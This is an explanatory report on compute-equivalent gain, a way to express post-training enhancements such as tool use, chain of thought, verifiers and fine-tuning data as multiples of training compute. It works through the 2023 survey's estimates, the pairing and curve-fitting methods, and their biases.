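# Compute-equivalent gain: measuring post-training enhancements in units of training compute

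## What a compute-equivalent gain is and where the measure came from

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures an improvement to an AI model in units of training compute, the arithmetic used to train the model. Developers often raise a model's performance after the main training is over, for example by connecting it to a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. The CEG of such a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the same kind of model to reach the same score on a given test without the technique. A CEG of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure under this name to compare techniques that help with quite different tasks.

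### Training compute, scaling and benchmarks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the long first phase of its development, the model works through an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the predictions improve. Researchers count the cost in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. For a dense transformer, the standard architecture in its plain form, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the total is roughly

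C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Of the 6 operations, about 2 go into making the prediction and about 4 into working out the adjustment. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and still relies on it. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A trained model that answers a question needs only the prediction step, about 2N operations per token. This running cost is inference compute.

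More training compute gives better models. The pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text, falls smoothly as compute grows and flattens towards a floor. Researchers call an equation fitted to this trend a scaling law. A developer can still waste compute by training a huge model on too little text or a tiny one on too much. Compute-optimal training divides the compute budget between parameters and tokens to get the best model the budget allows. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as the budget increases.

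A model's loss gives little indication of what it can do for people, so developers also report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH contains mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and HumanEval contains small programming tasks. Benchmark scores also tend to rise with training compute, though less evenly than loss falls.

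### Five ways to improve a finished model

Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training, and sort these techniques into five types.

Tool enhancements connect the model to other software. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning, a short further round of training on selected data, to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Prompting enhancements change only the model's input text. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

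A scaffold is a program around the model that structures its steps, memory, tools and calls to copies of the model. LATS, one of the scaffolds in the survey, has the model write code, run it, reflect on the failures and search through a tree of possible next moves. Solution-choice enhancements produce many candidate answers and pick one, either by majority vote or by using a verifier, which is a model trained to rate solutions. Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning. Google made Minerva, for instance, by fine-tuning the language model PaLM on scientific papers, keeping the formulas that ordinary text cleaning would have removed. The types overlap, since scaffolds often generate several candidate solutions too.

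Each of these techniques comes with a paper that reports a gain on some benchmark, but the gains are not directly comparable. Ten points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten points on a knowledge quiz, and a 10 per cent drop in perplexity (the pretraining loss on another scale) is not measured in points at all. Equal gains can also differ in significance within one benchmark. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is far more impressive than one from 89 to 94. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly every remaining error, while the second removes fewer than half.

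### The definition

Davidson and colleagues get around the problem by asking what each gain would have cost in training compute. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C and measure its performance p on the benchmark, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, again with optimal training.
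4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

The extra compute in the third step is used for more pretraining of the same general kind. If it were used for training on the benchmark's subject, the comparison would be between two enhancements.

A graph can show the CEG, with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and benchmark score on the vertical axis. The scores of models without the enhancement (plain models) form a rising curve, and the scores of enhanced models form another above it. The vertical distance between the curves is the number of points gained. The CEG is the horizontal distance from the enhanced model's point at compute C to the point on the plain curve with the same score, at compute C′. In Davidson and colleagues' toy example, the plain curve reaches that score at five times the compute, so the CEG is 5.

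For a given improvement in score, the CEG depends on how steeply plain models' scores rise with compute. If an enhancement adds 7 points on a benchmark where plain models gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, its CEG is 10^0.7, or about 5. If plain models gain 35 points for each tenfold increase, the same 7 points give a CEG of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. So a large CEG can come from a strong enhancement or from a benchmark on which extra pretraining achieves little.

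A CEG is always specific to one benchmark and one model family, meaning models of different sizes with the same architecture, data and training method. A family with a different relation between compute and score would give a different C′ for the same p*. A CEG of 5 also doesn't mean that an enhancement is as useful overall as five times the training compute, because pretraining tends to improve a model across many tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic.

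Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one, but they note that one could equally ask how much less the enhanced model would need to match the plain one. On the graph, the second question measures the horizontal distance between the curves at the plain score instead of the enhanced score. The two answers agree if the curves are parallel, but can differ if the enhancement's benefit changes with model size. For example, suppose both curves start at 20 points, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain score and 15 to the enhanced score. At 100 times the starting compute, the plain model scores 40 and the enhanced model 50. The plain model needs 1,000 times the starting compute to score 50, which gives a CEG of 10. The enhanced model needs about 22 times the starting compute to score 40, which gives a CEG of about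 4.6. Anyone who reports a CEG for such an enhancement should therefore say whether they measured it at the plain score or the enhanced score.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were holding performance fixed and counting compute before the term "compute-equivalent gain" existed. Hernandez and Brown took the approach from classical computer science, which judges a sorting algorithm by how much computation it needs to finish a sort. Their baseline was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They trained later architectures until each matched AlexNet's 79.1 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark (a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses), then added up the operations used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less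 compute.

That figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the saving would have been 30-fold if training had ended there. A badly chosen stopping point for the reference model inflates the gain, which is why the first step of the CEG definition requires optimal training.

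The same paper contains an early account of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they match those of 2018. The third step of the CEG definition is the same exercise, except that the improvement to be matched comes from a prompt or a tool rather than six years of research. Hernandez and Brown also warn that for a task no earlier system could do, the calculation may give an astronomical number with little meaning, and they advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases.

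Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single fixed threshold with a statistical model of many published image classifiers, in which better algorithms can act as a multiplier on compute, data or both. They found that new algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months, and had no discernible effect on the data needed. This is some support for treating an innovation as equivalent to extra compute, at least in that field. They also argue that a fixed threshold makes new algorithms look unimportant if it is easy enough for old methods to reach with more compute, while old methods might need an almost arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard one. They estimate that the choice of threshold could change the pace Hernandez and Brown measured by around a factor of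 ten. A CEG uses the enhanced model's score as the threshold, so it is sensitive in the same way.

The measure most similar to the CEG comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, wanted scaling laws for video games, but game scores do not rise smoothly with training. In the shooter StarPilot, the player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes real skill at aiming and dodging, but raising the average to 15 or 20 takes little more. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in compute instead of score. They defined a player's "intrinsic performance" as the minimum compute with which any model in a given family reaches the same average score.

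Davidson and colleagues acknowledge borrowing the idea of intrinsic performance, and they describe the CEG as a ratio of two intrinsic performances. This is why the CEG doesn't depend on the benchmark's units. Intrinsic performance depends only on which models score equally well, so rescaling the benchmark in any way that preserves the order of the scores leaves C′ unchanged.

A fourth line of work looked at the compute used to run models. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, studied five techniques that trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, at constant performance. These included chain of thought and drawing many samples from a model. They expected that for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using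 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. The paper thus already valued techniques that users apply to a finished model in terms of training compute. Villalobos later worked with Davidson on the 2023 survey, which widened the question to enhancements that mostly don't change the compute needed for each answer.

### What the 2023 survey did and found

For each enhancement, Davidson and colleagues took scores from one published paper, usually the one that introduced it, and ran no experiments of their own. In most cases they looked for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it. This comparison gives a lower limit on the gain, so many of their figures are given as "above" some value. They measured each gain at the model size used in the original paper.

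The survey reports two compute figures alongside each gain. The first is the one-time compute for fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute. Toolformer was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or about 260 million tokens. For its 6 billion parameters, the rule of 6 × N × D gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a tenth of one per cent of the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP used to pretrain the underlying model. The second figure is the increase in inference compute per answer. The survey leaves out human labour, which can be the larger expense. One verifier it covers was trained on 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

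| Enhancement | Type | CEG | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tool | above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark; lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
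| LATS | Scaffolding | above 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Data | about 5 on science benchmarks; above 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| Explanations from a larger model (Orca) | Data | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |
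| Human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | Data | above 3,900 on instruction following; no gain on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had compute-equivalent gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as pretraining. Epoch AI's web summary of the paper gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks.

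The spread within a row matters as much as the headline figure. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, although it had a translation tool. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from human raters who compared its answers with those of other models, and it had been trained to please raters like these. Davidson and colleagues are not very confident in any single estimate but are more confident in the general picture. That is reasonable for random noise, but pooling the estimates does not remove a bias they share. People who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well, and papers are more likely to include a comparison with a bigger plain model when the result favors the technique.

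The survey covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and its cost figures are now more dated than its method. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The compute used for an enhancement on that scale is no longer negligible compared with pretraining. Much of the new effort goes into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through long chains of thought. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this has probably sped up AI progress in general. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter lists a gain of roughly 10 from early reasoning models on mathematics and science benchmarks, but adds that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

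### One name for two things, and two names for one

The term has since spread to changes in pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a "compute equivalent gain" for the transformer architecture. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimates CEGs for several pretraining techniques by experiment. It divides the number of training steps a baseline model needs to reach a certain loss by the number the improved model needs to reach the same loss. This ratio of steps equals a ratio of compute only if each step uses the same amount of compute in both runs.

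*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Davidson and colleagues for the framework but treats the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. It does so with good reason, because the gain varied in its results: the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of network, was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The paper also starts from the compute used by the baseline and works out how little the improved method needs to match it, which is the other of the two readings that Davidson and colleagues allow.

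A paper can also measure what this report calls a CEG without using the term, as *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) does. Letting the model Llama 3.1 8B look up passages from a store of pretraining text was worth a factor of 3.56 in training compute on MMLU, and all the paper's methods together were worth a factor of at least 11. In *LeRoPE* (2026), however, "compute multiplier" refers to a change in how a transformer encodes word order, one that must be made before pretraining begins.

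Readers who see either term should check what differed between the two models and whether they were matched on loss or on a benchmark score. If a new architecture gives a factor of 10 measured on loss, a developer can train an equally good predictor of text with a tenth of the compute. A factor of 10 from a verifier on a mathematics benchmark doesn't reduce the compute needed for any training run, and it applies only to that benchmark.

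## Finding a lower bound by comparing a small enhanced model with a larger plain one

C′, the compute at which a plain model would match the enhanced score, is difficult to measure because there is rarely a plain model of exactly the right size. Davidson and colleagues therefore mostly settled for a lower bound, taken from published cases in which a small enhanced model outscored a larger plain one.

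### The procedure

Davidson and colleagues set out the method in an appendix. In order, the steps are:

1. Choose a paper that tests the enhancement, and list the benchmarks on which it reports scores both with and without it.
2. For each benchmark, find every case where an enhanced model outscores a plain model that used more training compute.
3. Check that the two models have the same architecture and training method, and differ only in size, amount of data and the enhancement. If there is no such pair, take the most similar one available.
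4. Divide the plain model's training compute by the enhanced model's.
5. Keep the highest ratio for each benchmark, unless there is a specific reason to reject that pair.
6. Record anything else that could have raised or lowered the figure.

Suppose an enhanced model trained with compute C scores 40 points, and a plain model trained with 10C scores 37. Plain scores rise with compute, so a plain model would need more than 10C to reach 40. The CEG is therefore above 10, but it could be 12 or 500. The argument fails if extra compute doesn't reliably raise plain scores on the benchmark, if the larger model was trained inefficiently, or if the three-point lead is due to chance.

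A pair in which the enhanced model loses gives an upper bound. If the plain model with 10C had scored 45, the CEG would be below 10. Someone with both kinds of pair can report a range.

Davidson and colleagues also accept a near-tie as a rough point estimate of the CEG, provided the shortfall is small relative to the variation in scores across model sizes. If the enhanced model falls d points short, and plain models gain s points for each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio overstates the CEG by a factor of 10^(d/s). A two-point shortfall inflates the estimate by about a quarter if plain models gain 20 points per tenfold increase, but more than triples it if they gain only 4.

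### A verifier for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of these and kept 1,000 for testing. In the baseline, each model gave one answer to each test problem.

For the enhanced condition, a fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and each solution was labelled right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter (6B) model with a verifier slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175B model.

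All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the tokens cancel in the rule 6 × N × D and the compute ratio equals the parameter ratio. Davidson and colleagues report a CEG above 26, but dividing 175 billion parameters by 6 billion gives about 29, and Cobbe and colleagues wrote of a gain equivalent to a model about 30 times larger. The slightly lower figure of 26 fits a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a size that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere for GPT-3.

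The "plain" model in this pair had already been fine-tuned on GSM8K problems, and both models could use a calculator, so the 26 is the gain from adding verification to those two aids. The gain also depends on having enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues found no benefit from verification with small training sets, probably because the verifiers overfitted to the correct answers.

### AlphaCode's combined techniques

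The AlphaCode example needs the number of tokens as well as parameters. DeepMind's AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), writes programs for competitive-programming problems. In the setting used here, a model writes 1,000 candidate programs for a problem, and the system discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement and submits ten of the rest. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes a set of hidden tests.

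DeepMind added six techniques to this baseline. Five changed the fine-tuning, and the sixth grouped candidate programs by their behaviour on extra test inputs, so that the ten submissions would differ from one another. The 1B model solved 6.7 per cent of problems without the six techniques and 12.2 per cent with them. The 300M model solved 7.5 per cent with them, which puts it ahead of the plain 1B model. The training compute of the two models was roughly:

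- 300M model: 6 × 284 million × 354 billion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- 1B model: 6 × 1.1 billion × 590 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

The ratio is about 6.5, which Davidson and colleagues give as 6 (and in one sentence as 5). Comparing parameters alone would give 3.9, but the larger model was also trained on 1.7 times as many tokens.

The compute in this example is well documented, but the lead of 0.8 percentage points is only about one problem, since DeepMind measured these scores on 117 problems. The 95 per cent interval for the plain 1B model, 6.5 to 6.8 per cent, reflects variation between fine-tuning runs and between samples of programs, but not between sets of problems. A different set of 117 problems could easily move a score of 7 per cent by two points, though some of that movement would cancel out because both models attempt the same problems. Davidson and colleagues add that the small model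 also won when the models wrote 10,000, 100,000 or a million programs per problem, which makes the ordering more secure for these 117 problems but not for others.

### Orca and ChatGPT

Orca is a much weaker case. To make it, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's openly available LLaMA-13B on 5 million explanations written by ChatGPT and 1 million written by GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues judged that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, estimated that ChatGPT had used about ten times as much training compute, and reported a CEG of about 10.

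Orca matches ChatGPT on one of the two benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7 and ChatGPT 48.9. On AGIEval, which consists of questions from professional and academic exams, Orca scored 41.7 and ChatGPT 47.2. GPT-4 scored 62 on AGIEval, and Davidson and colleagues put its training compute at ten times that of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. If the tenfold increase accounts for GPT-4's 14.8-point lead over ChatGPT, Orca's 5.5-point shortfall corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in compute. Treating the two models as equal overstates the gain by that factor, so the gain on AGIEval is closer to 4 than to 10.

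The compute estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute. Orca's is easy to calculate. It is 6 × 13 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens, plus a little for fine-tuning, or about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's total lay between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's estimated total, which is 4 to 24 times Orca's, and took the geometric midpoint.

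Later evidence suggests that even this range may be too narrow. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) worked out the width of one of the internal layers of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, from the probabilities it returned to users. They inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters (those used to process each token). If a model of that size had been trained on the same trillion tokens as LLaMA-13B, its training would have taken about half as much compute as Orca's, and a tie would imply a CEG of about 0.5. But OpenAI may have trained it on far more text, and the version Finlayson and colleagues tested, from early 2024, may not be the same size as the one Mukherjee and colleagues compared with Orca.

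ChatGPT was not a plain model either. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human conversations, and it was one of Orca's teachers. A plain model with the same pretraining would probably have scored lower, which suggests that the estimated gain is too small. Other differences between the two model families, such as their training data, could make the estimate too high or too low. A cleaner test would compare Orca with larger LLaMA models that had not learned from a teacher's explanations.

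Toolformer is the only other estimate in the survey that Davidson and colleagues list as comparing models from different families, and they treat such comparisons as a source of noise. Treating them this way is fair when the differences between families are unrelated to the enhancement. But a newer family often has better data or architecture, and if the enhanced model comes from that family, the enhancement also gets credit for those improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that its own estimates from published models have the same weakness, because they don't account for differences in training data.

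Finding a clean pair has become harder for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats OpenAI's o3 as the reasoning counterpart of GPT-4o but acknowledges that o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3 looks like the plain counterpart of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but V3 was trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1. When a supposedly plain model already has some of the enhancement's benefit, the estimated gain is too low.

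### The gaps between model sizes

Many of the published figures are ratios between the sizes of available models. All the models within each family in this table were trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio is again the parameter ratio.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Reported ratio | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7B and 13B | about 2 | Solved examples in the prompt, on two benchmarks |
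| GPT-3 | 13B and 175B | about 13 | Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B and 175B | 26 | Solved examples on SuperGLUE; verifier on GSM8K |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B and 175B | 130 | InstructGPT, on three language benchmarks |
| PaLM | 62B and 540B | 9 | Chain of thought |
| PaLM | 8B and 540B | 67 | Minerva, on mathematics |
| Baselines for RETRO | 425M and 7.5B | 17 | Looking up similar passages, on web text |
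| Baselines for RETRO | 172M and 7.5B | 43 | Looking up similar passages, on Wikipedia text |
| GPT-Neo | 125M and 2.7B | 22 | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote itself |

GPT-3 has no model above 175B, so 26 is the highest lower bound that any enhancement of the 6.7B model could get. True CEGs of 30 and 3,000 would both appear as "above 26", so solved examples and verifiers may not be equally powerful even though both have a figure of 26.

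The comparison misses small gains in the same way. Suppose an enhancement of PaLM 62B has a true CEG of 5. The next size up is 540B, which took about nine times as much compute, so the enhanced model loses to it, and we can report only that it beats the plain 62B model. With a true CEG of 10, the enhanced model would narrowly beat the 540B model, and its gain would be reported as "above 9". A survey that collects lower bounds from model families with large gaps between sizes will therefore contain few small values. This is a reason for caution about the finding that most enhancements have gains above 5, since that pattern is partly due to those gaps.

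A larger plain model that the enhanced model fails to beat gives a useful upper bound. For example, Minerva 62B scored slightly below PaLM 540B on two easier benchmarks, so its CEG on them was below 9. Reporting both bounds shows how wide the gap was between the largest plain model beaten and the smallest one not beaten. The range narrows if a developer trains models at closely spaced sizes.

### Which pair to keep and which baseline to use

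Keeping the highest ratio would be correct if the CEG were the same at every model size and the scores had no noise, because the highest of several valid lower bounds is the most informative. In practice the gain varies with size, so the highest ratio may describe only the size at which the enhancement worked best. Noise also biases the highest ratio upward. If an enhanced model and a larger plain one are truly tied, each wins half the time. With four independent pairs like this, the enhanced model has a 94 per cent chance of winning at least once.

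The rule selects the highest ratio within a single benchmark, but readers also tend to remember the highest figure across benchmarks. RETRO, which looks up relevant passages during prediction, had a CEG of 43 on Wikipedia text and 17 on web text, and it had almost no effect on two other benchmarks. The web text figure is the higher of two qualifying ratios, 8 and 17. Anyone reporting a CEG should list every pair, including those in which the enhanced model did worse.

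Davidson and colleagues made several exceptions to the rule. Where a paper had more than one plain baseline, they used the strongest, which lowers the CEG. They did this for the verifier trained on human judgements of single reasoning steps, which they compared with the best verifier trained only on final answers. They discarded pairs with several enhancements when they wanted to measure the effect of one. They also preferred results from the largest fine-tuning dataset because they were more interested in more capable models. This last choice can raise the CEG, as it does on GSM8K.

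The strongest baseline is the right one for measuring what an enhancement adds to good existing practice, but what counts as good practice changes. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned models that scoring 80 per cent on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 68.2 per cent without a verifier, after fine-tuning on synthetic problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5. Small models with verifiers passed 80 per cent. A verifier's CEG would be different if the baseline had this better training data. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar dependence for architectures, where the gain from one type of transformer depends on whether the reference model is an LSTM, an early transformer or a later one.

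Davidson and colleagues also excluded benchmarks on which another language model grades the answers. Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model as Orca, shows why. GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 prompts at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, but on BIG-Bench Hard, where answers are either right or wrong, it achieved 48 per cent of ChatGPT's score. A comparison based on GPT-4's ratings would have made the two models look nearly equal despite a large difference in reasoning ability.

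### Models that are not trained compute-optimally

The definition requires compute-optimal training, but few of the models in these pairs were trained that way. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' work, under which the optimal number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. Combined with C ≈ 6 × N × D, this gives about 24 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 175B was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM 540B on 1.4, so both were far too large for the amount of text used to train them.

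If the larger, plain model is undertrained, the CEG comes out too high. A smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same score with less compute, so the numerator of the ratio is too big. If half of GPT-3 175B's compute would have been enough for its score, a bound of 26 should be 13. Many of the survey's "above" figures are therefore not strict lower bounds, because they rely on GPT-3 175B or PaLM 540B. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem for chain of thought on PaLM and found much smaller gains with other models that they expected to be better trained.

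The CEG is instead too low when the small model was trained on more text than is optimal, because its training took more compute than its plain score required, which makes the denominator too large. PaLM 8B was trained on about 98 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 6.7B on about 45. This offsets part of the error from the larger PaLM and GPT-3 models, but probably not all of it, since those are much further from the optimum. Developers often overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run, so pairs that use such models are likely to have this downward bias.

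The rule suggests that both AlphaCode models were trained on too many tokens, about 1,250 per parameter for the 300M model and 540 for the 1B model. The smaller model is further from the optimum, so a CEG of 6 would be slightly low. This inference is tentative because Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from the loss of models trained on general text, whereas AlphaCode was trained on code.

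### What authors choose to report

The pairing method only works on papers that include a larger plain model. Researchers are more likely to publish such a comparison when it flatters their method, which biases the estimates upwards, and keeping the highest ratio adds to the bias. Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, listed the equivalence to a 30-fold increase in model size among their main contributions. Their experiment supports the comparison, but researchers whose small enhanced model did worse than the large plain one would have had little reason to highlight the result.

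Missing comparisons are hard to correct for because nobody knows how many there are. A useful check is to apply the technique to a model family whose developer had no stake in the technique, and to choose the benchmark and the pair of model sizes before seeing any scores.

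## Fitting a curve across model sizes and reading the gain off it

Comparing two models gives only a bound on the gain, and the possible bounds are limited to the ratios between the model sizes that developers have trained. A curve fitted to the scores of several plain models estimates how much compute a plain model would need to reach any score, including the enhanced model's, even if nobody has trained a plain model with that much compute. This estimate depends on the curve's shape, and a modest error in the curve's steepness can double or halve the estimated gain.

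### The calculation

Davidson and colleagues describe the method in the same appendix as the pairing procedure. Take plain models from one family and fit a function f that gives the score p for training compute C. Then find the compute at which f reaches the enhanced score p*, and divide it by the compute C used to train the enhanced model:

CEG = f⁻¹(p*) / C

The inverse function f⁻¹ takes a score and returns an amount of compute. It exists only where the curve keeps rising. If plain scores level off or fall, a given score may correspond to several amounts of compute or to none.

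The simplest choice for f is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis:

p = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here b is the slope, the number of points plain models gain for each tenfold increase in compute. The line reaches p* where log₁₀ C′ = (p* − a)/b. Subtracting log₁₀ C = (p − a)/b removes the intercept a:

log₁₀ CEG = (p* − p) / b

The logarithm of the gain is the score gap divided by the slope.

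The p in this formula is the score on the line at compute C, which may differ from the plain model's actual score, s. Suppose the plain model scored two points above the line because it was trained on unusually good data. The enhanced model, built on the same base, also has those two points, and the formula includes them in the enhancement's gain. This can be checked by putting s through the same calculation. The result, f⁻¹(s)/C, should be close to 1. If it is 1.8, the gain calculated for the enhancement is probably too high by the same factor.

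A straight line has no floor or ceiling, but a benchmark has both. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25 per cent, and no model can score above 100. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, allows for this:

p = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

L is the floor, U the ceiling, m the midpoint on the compute axis and k the steepness. If q = (p − L)/(U − L) is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling, the gain is

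log₁₀ CEG = [ln(q*/(1 − q*)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / k

This is again a gap divided by a slope, but the gap is now measured in log-odds, which stretch the scale near the floor and the ceiling. On a benchmark with a floor of 25, a ceiling of 100 and a k of 1.5, a 15-point rise from 40 to 55 gives a CEG of about 4.5, while a 15-point rise from 80 to 95 gives about 12.

Near the top of the score range, the CEG depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If 3 per cent of the questions have wrong answer keys, so that the true ceiling is 97, the rise from 80 to 95 gives a CEG of about 39 at the same steepness. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of their curve with an adjustable ceiling.

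Their basic curve has only two parameters. For an accuracy Q between 0 and 1, it is

−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0. The curve is S-shaped without a separate parameter for the midpoint, and it is easy to invert: CEG = (ln Q / ln Q*)^(1/α), where Q and Q* are the accuracies without and with the enhancement. With an α of 0.2, a rise from 40 to 50 per cent gives a CEG of about 4.

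### How many plain models the fit needs

Davidson and colleagues ask for plain scores at three or more scales and a simple curve that fits them well. Two models are too few because a straight line passes through any two points exactly, so the fit can't reveal noise or a bend. A sigmoid with a known floor and ceiling also has two free parameters, so it too needs at least three models. Estimating the floor and ceiling from the data raises the number of parameters to four, and the fit then needs at least five models, including some near each end of the curve.

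Several of the survey's estimates rest on only two plain models, so a small change in the gap between those models can change the estimate a lot. One example is the estimate for LATS, a tree-searching scaffold, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute. LATS scored 71 and an earlier scaffold, ReAct, scored 32. The 39-point gap gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400, which they call very uncertain. If the models had differed by 20 points instead of 15, the estimate would have been about 90.

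The other estimate, the second for chain of thought, uses results that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight benchmarks, and 0.05 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Without chain of thought, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one on AQuA, so the line sloped downwards and the formula turned an improvement into an apparent loss of 95 per cent of the compute. Davidson and colleagues rightly dismiss that figure as meaningless. The other seven figures are less obviously wrong, but they also rely on slopes drawn from two models, with no third model to check them against.

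An estimate based on three model sizes can still be wrong if the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores of PaLM's three sizes to estimate the gains of Minerva, the version fine-tuned on scientific papers.

| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG of fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 |
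| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

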